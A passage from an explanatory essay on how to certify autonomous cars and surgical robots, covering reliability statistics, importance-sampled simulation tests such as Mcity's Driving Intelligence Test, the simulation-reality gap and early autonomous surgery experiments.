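When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so an observer must watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion without failure.

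These results concern failure rates far lower than an operating room requires. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned robotic surgery, then only a proposal, as a field where a moderately reliable machine could reduce risk because the human activity it replaces often goes wrong. A clinical trial of a thousand operations is large but feasible, unlike a road test of 11 billion miles. The obstacle in surgery is that each trial operation must be performed on a real patient.

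### Adding what the examiner already knew

The zero-failure bound uses no evidence from before the test. Bayesian inference includes that evidence through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. But people often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and when failures are rare, the assumptions hidden in that prior can determine the conclusion.

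Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits that statement.

Suppose that a surgical robot must have an injury rate below 0.3%, that its engineers aimed for 0.03%, and that earlier evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that they succeeded. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.03% and a 10% chance that it is just over 0.3%, the unacceptable rate that is hardest to expose. After *n* operations without injury, the assessor's confidence that the robot is acceptable is

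0.9 × 0.9997ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9997ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.997ⁿ).

With 277 clean operations, this comes to 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The answer depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the robot meets its goal | Clean operations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,902 |
| 50% | 1,089 |
| 90% | 277 |
| 95% | None |

The driving figures follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. The car must drive 69 million miles if they start 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they start only 10% confident. The classical formula requires 275 million.

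A single failure can eliminate the reduction in required trials. Suppose the assessor thinks that no robot could have an injury rate below one in 100,000. If the surgical robot injures one patient, the requirement rises from 277 operations to about 2,160, which is more than the 1,580 under the classical formula. An injury is very unlikely if the robot is nearly perfect, so it greatly weakens the belief that had made the short test sufficient.

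Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would therefore justify 90%. But in this example, showing that even one earlier robot met the 0.03% goal would take about 10,000 operations without a failure, and no developer of learned surgical robots has a record like that. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a separate unit that brings a car to a safe stop. This is more promising, provided that the mechanism detects the danger.

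An exam result could also supply the starting confidence. In the earlier example of a short test for an unfamiliar kind of candidate, 56% of the candidates that passed were competent. If "competent" meant meeting the 0.03% goal, the robot would still need about 1,000 failure-free operations, so passing that exam would not reduce the number required.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that is cautious about the failure rate may be too optimistic about the chance of handling the next thousand cases without a failure, so assessors can't get a conservative answer just by picking a pessimistic prior.

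### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations are too optimistic if the trials resemble each other. For example, a robot might injure 3% of patients at the one hospital in ten whose cameras cause it to make errors, and nobody elsewhere. Its overall injury rate would be 0.3%. If an examiner watched 1,000 operations at one randomly chosen hospital, the robot would have a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 5% if the operations were independent. If the examiner watched 20 operations at each of 50 hospitals, the chance would fall to about 10%.

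Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without rejecting it. In their examples, the assessor gave a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A good system would produce an extremely long failure-free run, but so would a bad one if the tests were all easy in the same way or the examiner was missing errors. Running more of the same tests cannot distinguish these explanations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) even describes cases in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than one with none.

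The fall to zero is extreme and results from always resolving uncertainty in the least favourable way. But it is another reason to test in new places rather than add more cases from the same one.

### Changes in the software and the surroundings

The formulas also assume that the system and its environment do not change. Developers update driving software often, and a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except by running it again for a long time.

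Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record counts toward a new version. If the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles from the earlier example, and the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has direct evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal, only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

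The same figures apply when a car with the same software moves to another city. In a 2016 email discussion of the RAND results, Peter Bishop calculated that 100 cars could match the human crash rate with 10,000 crash-free miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to encounter the same conditions as often as human drivers do.

### Can minor events stand in for rare disasters?

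Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so a test based on crashes is about 170 times shorter. Near misses and hard braking are more common still. If such events had a fixed relationship with serious harm, an examiner could count them instead.

Betschinske and colleagues describe how to convert the limit. Suppose society accepts one death per 100 million miles from cars drifting out of their lane, and one drift in 1,000 is fatal. The car may then drift once per 100,000 miles, and testers need 300,000 clean miles to show this instead of 300 million. Both the frequency of the minor event and its chance of causing harm may be uncertain. If testers estimate each with 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence.

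The weak point is the assumption that one drift in 1,000 is fatal. Researchers would usually have to take that rate from human crashes or an older system, and the new system's rate may differ. If one drift in 100 is fatal for the new car, a car that just meets the proxy limit will cause ten times the accepted number of deaths. There is good reason to expect a difference, because human drivers who nearly hit someone have often seen the person late and braked hard, while software that fails to recognise a person may not brake at all. Its collisions could therefore be rarer but more severe.

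Surgery has the same problem. Surgeons usually injure a bile duct because they mistake it for another structure, so a robot's scrapes and small bleeds may be a poor measure of how likely it is to make that mistake. A better proxy would be the number of times the robot chose the wrong structure and a supervising surgeon stopped it.

Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are a particularly poor proxy for safety. A company can reduce the count by moving to easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues modelled 51 months of Waymo's disengagements in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They concluded in a 2020 paper that trends in disengagements help a company plan its testing but should not be used to support safety claims.

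Even a good proxy needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if logs record a safety monitor's mistakes without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers.

Minor events are still useful for rejecting systems. A car that often brakes at the last moment has a problem, whatever the exact ratio of near misses to deaths. A low count of minor events is much weaker evidence that serious crashes will be rare.

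### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, who worked with the car-parts company Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance engineers must drive. These included Bayesian statistics, proxies, simulated driving and routes chosen for their hazards. They found substantial shortcomings or unanswered questions in all ten, and nothing that could fully replace testing on real roads.

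Sequential testing is among the easiest methods to use. The examiner decides in advance what happens after a failure. For example, a robot could pass by completing 1,100 operations without injuring a patient. If it injured one patient in those 1,100, it could still pass by completing another 750 without an injury, for a total of 1,850. A robot with a 0.3% injury rate would still have only a 5% chance of passing. The robot with a 0.1% rate would pass about 51% of the time, up from 37% in the simple test, but some candidates would need more operations.

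Another approach uses redundancy. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. Testers could then check each sensor with about 30,000 pedestrians. But if just 1% of the camera's misses coincide with the laser's, the true rate is one in a million, a hundred times worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Two networks trained on the same data could easily fail on the same inputs. Measuring such rare joint failures directly would again require a long test.

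Testers can also concentrate on difficult scenarios instead of driving ordinary miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that neither method is always better. Scenario tests may find more faults, but fixing a fault that would surface once in 5,000 years improves safety less than fixing one that would surface every five years.

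With staged deployment, some of the evidence arrives only after the exam. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough sense of scale. After a million crash-free miles, an observer who began with no prior view would put the chance of another 100,000 miles without a crash at 91%, but the chance of another 10 million at only 9%. A regulator could therefore let the fleet grow in small steps, as long as the software and the roads stay similar enough for the earlier miles to count as evidence.

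## Can simulation supply the dangers that are too rare to wait for?

Test drives have to be long because almost every mile is uneventful. In a simulator, an examiner can make dangerous events common and then correct the crash rate for the extra danger. This method, called importance sampling, can replace millions of simulated tests with thousands. But the corrected rate applies to the simulated traffic, and showing that it also applies to real traffic is a separate, harder task.

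### How the correction works

Call one stretch of simulated driving an episode. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of episode *x* in ordinary traffic, and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test, where danger is more common. Each episode gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)

and after *n* test episodes the estimated crash rate is

*R* = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) × *c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if episode *i* ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. Reweighting a held-out score works the same way, except that here the examiner chooses the mix of cases.

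Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary episodes, and the simulator raises that to one in two. Each episode with a cut-in has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the car crashes in 50 of 1,000 test episodes, always after a cut-in, the weighted crashes add up to 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives a rate of one crash per million ordinary episodes. Without importance sampling, the examiner would need about 50 million episodes to see 50 crashes.

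### How the Driving Intelligence Test picks a challenger

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test applies importance sampling to whole trips, whereas the Behavioral Competency Test examines one skill at a time. Liu and colleagues start with simulated traffic in which every vehicle behaves like the human drivers in recorded data. At each moment, the program considers every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make and multiplies two numbers:

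criticality = (chance that a human would make the manoeuvre) × (chance that it would cause a crash with the test car)

The program adds up the results for each vehicle, and the vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. It changes only that vehicle's behaviour, and all the others keep driving normally.

For example, a car in the next lane might have a 0.1% chance of cutting in during the next second, and a 20% chance of causing a crash if it did. Multiplying the two gives a criticality of 0.0002. A car ahead might have a 0.2% chance of braking hard, and a 1% chance of causing a crash if it did, for a criticality of 0.00002. The car in the next lane becomes the challenger because its criticality is higher.

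A University of Michigan team including Feng, Yan and Liu introduced the method in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). With probability ε, their program makes the challenger drive as a human would. Otherwise, it picks a dangerous manoeuvre, favouring the most critical ones. If ε is 0.5, the car in the example cuts in about half the time, and each cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the car stays in its lane, the weight is 2.

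The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights at every such moment. If a challenger had ten chances to cut in and took none, the episode would have a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Products like this make the estimate erratic, so Feng and colleagues changed as little as possible, altering fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the test car. One challenger at a time is usually enough, because crashes involving only one or two vehicles caused about 91.5% of US road deaths in 2018.

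The human-like part of the mixture keeps every possible manoeuvre in the test. If the program never tried a manoeuvre that could cause a crash, weighting the results could not make up for the missing crashes. Liu and colleagues describe the same mixture, but the formula they print leaves out the human-like part and multiplies the rest by 3,000, which cannot give a probability. This may only be a misprint, but an exam body would still need to publish the exact formula its program used.

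### How much faster is it?

Feng and colleagues tested two driving models in 400-metre episodes on a simulated highway. Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose how often the challenger should attack (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate with a 30% margin of error.

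| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, first driving model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, highway, second driving model | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on Mcity's track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

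The last two rows are not comparable with the others. The real car drove among virtual vehicles, and the researchers simplified the traffic model for these tests because even the accelerated version would have taken around 10,000 laps.

Feng and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in their 2023 paper by running 234 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million with importance sampling. The test car crashed about 20,000 times as often with importance sampling, but after weighting, the overall crash rates and the rates for each type of crash agreed within the margin of error.

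### What the test found in 2026

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, on a route with main roads, traffic lights and roundabouts. Traffic varied at random from lap to lap, and each lap ended when the car completed it or crashed.

Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware's estimated crash rate was roughly 1,000 times as high.

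The laps also exposed three faults. In one roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, which a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The second was the failure, mentioned earlier, to slow down for aggressive drivers when Autoware had the right of way. In the third, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it expected a car on the cross street to run a red light. Its software for predicting other vehicles' movements ignored traffic lights. The first and third faults made the car stop rather than crash, so an examiner who looked only at the crash rate would have missed them.

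A car that crashes this often hardly needs an accelerated test. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce 100 crashes, enough to check the estimate independently. Importance sampling becomes essential for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver, about once in 330,000 miles. The evidence that the method works at that level comes mainly from the 2021 study, whose two driving models averaged about 513,000 and 1.54 million miles between crashes. Both were research models tested on a simulated highway, which is much simpler than a city.

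### A real car among virtual traffic

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a real Lincoln MKZ that ran Autoware on Mcity's empty track. A simulator added virtual vehicles to a digital copy of the track. It continuously received the Lincoln's position, so the virtual drivers could react to it, and sent the virtual vehicles' positions back to the Lincoln. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light from the side while the Lincoln had a green light. The Lincoln slowed down but "collided" with the virtual car, without putting anyone in danger.

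This setup, known as augmented reality, tests the real car's brakes, steering and delays. The platform can also draw virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, which would test its perception. In this experiment, however, the researchers sent Autoware the exact position of every object, as they had in simulation. They report various crashes consistent with the simulated ones but give no crash rate for the track, so the comparison is only a rough check.

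### When the sampler looks in the wrong place

Importance sampling works well only if the test makes the right events more common. In the cut-in example, half of the 1,000 episodes contain no cut-in, and each of those has a weight of about 2. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it crash in one ordinary episode per million, for example by misreading a shadow, which brings the car's true rate to two crashes per million episodes. In 1,999 of every 2,000 exams, the fault would not show up, and the estimate would be about one per million. In the other exam, one extra crash would raise the estimate to about 2,001 per million. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over many exams is correct, but an examiner who runs the exam once will almost certainly get about half the true rate.

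The Driving Intelligence Test is exposed to this problem because the examiner does not know how the car's software works. The test program estimates the chance of a crash from a model of human driving. If the car's software has trouble with a situation that human drivers find easy, the test program will not make that situation more common, and the test may never reveal the weakness.

A learned sampler can make matters worse. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained their neural network only on episodes it had generated itself, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The network could not learn that a manoeuvre was dangerous if it never generated it, and it could lower its measured error by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. The researchers solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed program, in which the challenger made a dangerous manoeuvre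 1% of the time and otherwise drove normally. They could detect the underestimate because they knew the correct rate from ordinary simulation, but an examiner testing a very safe car usually would not know that rate.

### Unbiased for which world?

Even a perfect sampler is accurate only for the simulated world. The 2023 paper calls its estimates unbiased in the sense that they match, on average, those from ordinary simulated traffic. If simulated drivers run red lights half as often as real ones, the test will underestimate red-light crashes by about half, however many laps it includes.

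Liu and colleagues support the realism of their simulated traffic by comparing its crashes with real ones. Human drivers in their simulated Mcity have 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types resembles that in Ann Arbor.

The methods paper shows that this match comes partly from calibration. Recordings of normal driving contain few crashes, so the researchers added human error. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers compared the simulated frequency of each crash type with the real one and adjusted the chances of different errors, by up to a factor of two at a time, repeating the process until the pattern matched. They do not describe keeping back any crash records for the final check, and without such records the comparison is like scoring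 a learned system on its own training data.

Many different kinds of traffic could produce three crashes per million miles. Drivers in one simulator might cut in often but brake well, while drivers in another rarely cut in but look at their phones. Both simulators could match the human crash rate, yet a car that handles cut-ins badly would do much worse in the first. Real drivers may also treat a driverless car differently from other cars, and human crash records don't show how.

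These doubts matter less for Autoware than they would for a safer car. If the simulated traffic exaggerated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a human. But for a car close to the human rate, a twofold error could decide the result. A simulator of this kind is therefore much better at showing that a car is unsafe than that it is safe.

Some hazards are missing from these simulations altogether. The 2021 traffic model used recordings from highways in dry daylight, and the 2023 work mainly varied the road layout and the movement of other vehicles. The 2026 test assumed daytime driving without rain. Such a simulator will never produce a flooded road, however long it runs. An examiner could add floods, but would then have to estimate how common they are. If that estimate were ten times too low, the contribution of flood crashes to the final rate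 would also be ten times too low.

### Simulated sensors

An experiment with a small model car shows how much a test can miss when it simulates sensor data or bypasses perception. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built indoor tracks with obstacles and copied them in a simulator. They tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. In the "mixed reality" tests, the real car drove on the real track while the researchers inserted virtual objects into its sensor data.

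| Test | Failures with the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, given exact obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |

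The simulator failed a neural network that drove the real track without trouble, and it passed the same network in a room where the real car always left the road. The last two rows are the most relevant to the Driving Intelligence Test. The real modular system failed half its runs when it had to find the obstacles itself and none when the researchers supplied their positions, so a test that supplied the positions would have missed those failures and certified the system.

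The researchers also tried combining real movement with fully simulated sensor data. This setup reproduced the real car's motion almost exactly, but the neural network still failed all five runs on the bend. In this experiment, realistic images mattered more than realistic steering. There were few runs, and results from a toy car in a laboratory may not apply to a robotaxi. Still, they give an examiner good reason to use augmented camera images on a track like Mcity's.

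Weather creates a similar difficulty. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Song et al., 2026) argues that an examiner cannot judge simulated rain by its stated intensity alone. The rain also has to be realistic and affect the car's perception as real rain does. A simulator could produce the right millimetres per hour and still leave pedestrians much easier to detect than they would be in a real storm.

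One possible solution is a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop. It could generate camera images that respond to the car's movements. Liu and colleagues think world models could make simulated sensor data and long simulations of human driving more realistic, but say that much research remains.

A world model is itself a learned system, so it will probably be least reliable in the rare situations that matter most for the exam. If a company trained its world model and its driving software on the same recordings, the exam could leave out the same hazards that the software never learned to handle. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each dangerous event in ordinary traffic, and a world model that generates convincing video does not necessarily provide that probability.

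### What should convince an examiner?

Researchers have studied the gap between simulation and reality extensively, but much of their work does not show an examiner whether a simulated test would give the same verdict as a real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. About three quarters tried to reduce the gap, for instance by making images or traffic more realistic, though how realistic a simulator looks does not determine how well it predicts crashes. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one kind, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour, and even those did not necessarily show which differences would change a test's verdict.

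The most useful evidence would be predictions made before the real tests. The examiner would run new cases in the simulator, record a pass or fail for each, and then repeat them on a track. Suppose the examiner randomly chose 59 cases that the simulator had marked as passes, and the real car passed them all. By the zero-failure formula, the examiner could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulator's passes in such cases were false. The cases would have to be difficult, because if the real car fails only 10 of 100, a simulator that always predicts a pass will be right 90 times and still be useless. For the same reason, the examiner should report false passes and false failures separately. A surgical simulator would need the same kind of check against real tissue.

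Track tests cannot cover high-speed crashes between vehicles, so the simulated traffic needs its own check. Researchers could calibrate the simulated drivers on crash records from some cities, then predict the rate and types of crashes in others. Accurate predictions would be much stronger evidence than the match between 2.93 and 3.00.

The examiner can test the sampler on cars with planted faults, such as ignoring cyclists at dusk or braking late on bends. If the faults are common enough for ordinary simulation to measure, the examiner can compare the crash rate it finds with the sampler's estimate. For the real candidate, the examiner should publish how much of the estimated rate comes from the few crashes with the largest weights. If a single crash in 3,000 laps accounts for half the estimate, another 3,000 laps could easily give a very different result.

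The certificate should state which parts of the test were real. Lambertenghi and colleagues list six such parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensor data, the car's estimate of its own position, its physical movement, and the computer and software that control it. In the Mcity track test, for example, the car and the road were real, the other traffic was virtual, and Autoware received the positions of objects directly.

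## What would an exam for a surgical robot contain?

Machines already cut human tissue without a hand on the instrument, but almost all of them follow a plan that a clinician has approved. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. *Surgery 4.0* places this at Level 4 and describes the same pattern in radiosurgery, where a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. An examiner can test these machines like other precision equipment, by comparing the cut or dose with the plan. A robot that learned to operate from examples chooses its movements based on its camera images, so the examiner must also test whether it chooses correctly.

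*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report that splits a medical machine's autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. An eye laser, for example, mainly executes. This split is more useful to an examiner than a single autonomy level because each function that a robot takes over from the surgeon needs its own test.

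### What robots have done on their own

The best-known early experiment tested STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had it sew together the cut ends of the small bowel in live pigs, through small incisions. A human operator picked one of the robot's stitching plans, and the robot carried it out. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR spaced and sized its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, in four animals. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that it placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals. The test was harder than one on a bench because the pigs breathed and their bowels moved, but STAR only had to sew, not find diseased bowel, remove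 it or control a serious bleed.

STAR relied largely on planning software written by engineers. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system. One neural network picks the next step, and a second turns that step and the camera images into movements of a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally controls by hand. The system learned from 17 hours of recordings of gallbladder removal in animal cadavers, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, a sequence of 17 actions. It succeeded on all eight pig organs, HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* reports, but took longer than a human surgeon, according to Electronics360.

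The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery, which is only the middle of the operation. It did not do the dissection that exposes them, when surgeons most often mistake one structure for another, or peel the gallbladder off the liver afterward. Organs on a bench also don't bleed or move with breathing, and pigs rarely have the inflamed, scarred gallbladders that make the operation dangerous in humans.

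In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a neural network on the recordings and let it control two robot arms to operate on four other live rabbits. It completed the operation in three of them, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds in each, including three to five seconds of cutting with electric current.

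The robot made the movements in each phase, but the surgeon inserted the instruments and told the robot by keypress when to move to the next phase, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 25% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, a safety limit stopped the arm before the network could act, and the team finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the arm's controller, not the network. Engineers need to know that, but an examiner should count the case as a failure, because the licence would cover the whole robot.

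In July 2025 Monogram Technologies completed what it called the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the company's trial will include 102 operations, with three months of follow-up. According to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*, the robot plans its cuts from a CT scan, and a foot pedal controls the cutting. Zimmer Biomet's *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss*, from 2026, still describes the autonomous version as in clinical trials. Bone is rigid and shows up clearly on a scan, so the trial mainly tests whether the robot follows a plan accurately.

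In other first-in-human work, the surgeon stays in control. Two surgeons used a new robot for cataract operations on ten patients without adverse events (UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*). In London in 2026, software highlighted nerves and blood vessels on live video while a surgeon removed a tumour from a man's pituitary gland (dpa-AFX's *Tumor Removed In First Live AI-assisted Sight-saving Brain Surgery*).

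### Tests made for human hands

Trainee surgeons start with simulator tasks, such as moving pegs between posts, cutting a circle out of gauze and tying knots with long instruments. Examiners mark the trainees on time and errors. Experienced surgeons then rate their work on models, on animals and in real operations, often with a standard scale. The Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which surgeons in Toronto developed in the 1990s, covers seven areas, including respect for tissue, economy of movement and knowledge of the procedure, each rated from 1 to 5. The Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), for surgeons who operate through a robot, covers depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, control of force, control of the robot, and autonomy, which here means needing little guidance.

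None of the six GEARS ratings depends directly on finding the right structure. A robot could score 30 out of 30 for quick, smooth and gentle movements while clipping the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the bowel, instead of the small cystic duct that drains the gallbladder. The mistake would lower its OSATS rating for knowledge of the procedure, but a robot that scored 1 there and 5 on everything else would still get 31 out of 35.

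The scales suit people better because people usually learn anatomy and dexterity over the same years, so a dexterous trainee has probably seen many gallbladders. A robot can have precise motors from the day it leaves the factory. Even if a rating predicts patients' outcomes for human surgeons, it may not for robots.

Dexterity tests can be a poor guide to a surgical robot's safety. Engineers and surgeons in California compared a humanoid robot, which a surgeon controls remotely, with other equipment on a peg-moving task. The humanoid averaged about two collisions, the da Vinci robot about half as many and ordinary hand-held instruments more than eight, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti*. Surgeons still do most keyhole operations with hand-held instruments, and the peg results don't show that the humanoid is safer for patients.

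Some parts of the human assessment carry over to robots. A pressure test for leaks in a bowel join gives the same information whether a surgeon or a robot sewed it. An examiner can assess respect for tissue with force sensors, or by looking for burns and tears afterwards, instead of relying on an impression of gentleness. Checklists of specific errors also work, as long as the worst errors mean an automatic fail.

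The most important part is supervised practice. American trainees in general surgery must take part in at least 850 major operations, and their supervisors let them do more of each operation as they improve. A robot could earn independence in the same way. But while a supervisor can ask a trainee to identify a structure before letting them cut it, a robot's examiner has to build that question into the test.

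### From simulators to patients

An examiner can choose among six settings, and the later ones do not simply replace the earlier ones.

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Behaviour in thousands of variations, including rare anatomy and disasters | Whether real tissue would stretch, tear and bleed in the same way |
| Synthetic tissue | Accuracy on identical models, so that candidates are easy to compare | Whether the robot recognises real anatomy |
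| Animal organs | Handling of real tissue, and damage that an examiner can inspect afterwards | Breathing, natural blood flow and human anatomy |
| Live animals | Bleeding, movement and recovery after the operation | Human anatomy and most human disease |
| Human cadavers | Human anatomy and its natural variation | Normal bleeding, healing and the feel of living tissue |
| Supervised patients | The real task, including recovery | What the robot would have done without the supervisor |

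Yee and colleagues used a simulator to choose among 31 designs for their robot. They modelled the organs on depth recordings of a dead rabbit and gave each design 16 attempts. One hard failure was a "trocar violation", in which an instrument moved more than 10 mm from the point where it enters the abdomen. In one series of five designs, they retrained progressively more of the image-processing network. The error on held-out recordings fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts with a trocar violation rose from 6% to 69%, so an examiner who ranked the five by held-out error would have put the design with the most violations first.

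The simulator also showed when a model was too cautious. A general model for medical robots rarely strayed from the entry point, but it never closed the robot's jaws on tissue, so it could not have performed an operation. The simulator predicted actual violation rates less accurately. The design the researchers chose had violations in three of 16 simulated attempts and none in 15 sessions on a real cadaver. They had used typical values for soft-tissue stiffness rather than measuring the specimen's. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, writes that surgical simulators are often limited by the quality of their data.

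Synthetic anatomical models make scoring easier, but a poor scoring rule can still hide a bad cut. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, trained a machine learning model on recordings of 21 human knee replacements and tested it on an artificial knee. Over seven trials, it averaged an 86% success rate on the six standard cuts. They judged success by the average distance between the planned and actual surfaces across all six. Five perfect cuts and one that was 3 mm off would average only 0.5 mm, so an exam should set a limit for each cut.

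Surgical researchers already have good designs for comparing candidates on models and animals. *Performance with robotic surgery versus 3D- and 2D-laparoscopy* (Zwart, Jones and colleagues, 2021) pooled two randomised trials in which surgeons joined ducts on model tissue with different equipment. *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses* (Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised crossover experiment in living tissue, where the same people used both methods in random order. An examiner could likewise assign matched specimens at random to the robot and to competent surgeons.

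Live animals add complications that nobody planned. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two operations in which a surgeon removed pigs' gallbladders through humanoid robots. The first went smoothly. Centrum.cz reports that in the second, some bile leaked and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached, so the team had to use suction and cautery. An organ on a bench would not have bled without a pump. But even 20 pigs would be too few to show how often such complications happen, and ethics committees would rightly object to using hundreds.

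Cadavers have human anatomy, including the unusual branches that cause injuries. Technicians can pump fluid through the vessels to imitate bleeding, but the tissue does not clot or heal. The first supervised patients are therefore the first test that combines human anatomy with living tissue, and there are always too few of them to rule out low failure rates. If all 102 knee operations in the Indian trial went well, the zero-failure formula would rule out only serious failure rates above 2.9%.

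### Why surgery has no equivalent of ordinary miles

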